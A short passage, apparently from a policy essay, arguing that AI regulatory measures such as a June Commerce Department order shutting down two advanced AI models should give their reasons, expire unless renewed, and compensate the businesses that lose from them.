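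Most of these measures are still proposals, so their supporters cannot fairly be expected to list victims, but they could already say which groups would lose and who would compensate them.

The June order would have been the easiest to improve. The Commerce Department could have published its reasons, made the order expire on a set date unless officials renewed it, and let customers claim compensation for their losses. If 1,000 small companies had each lost $38,000, compensating them would have cost $38 million. The government could have afforded that, given that it thought the danger grave enough to shut down two of the world's most advanced AI models.
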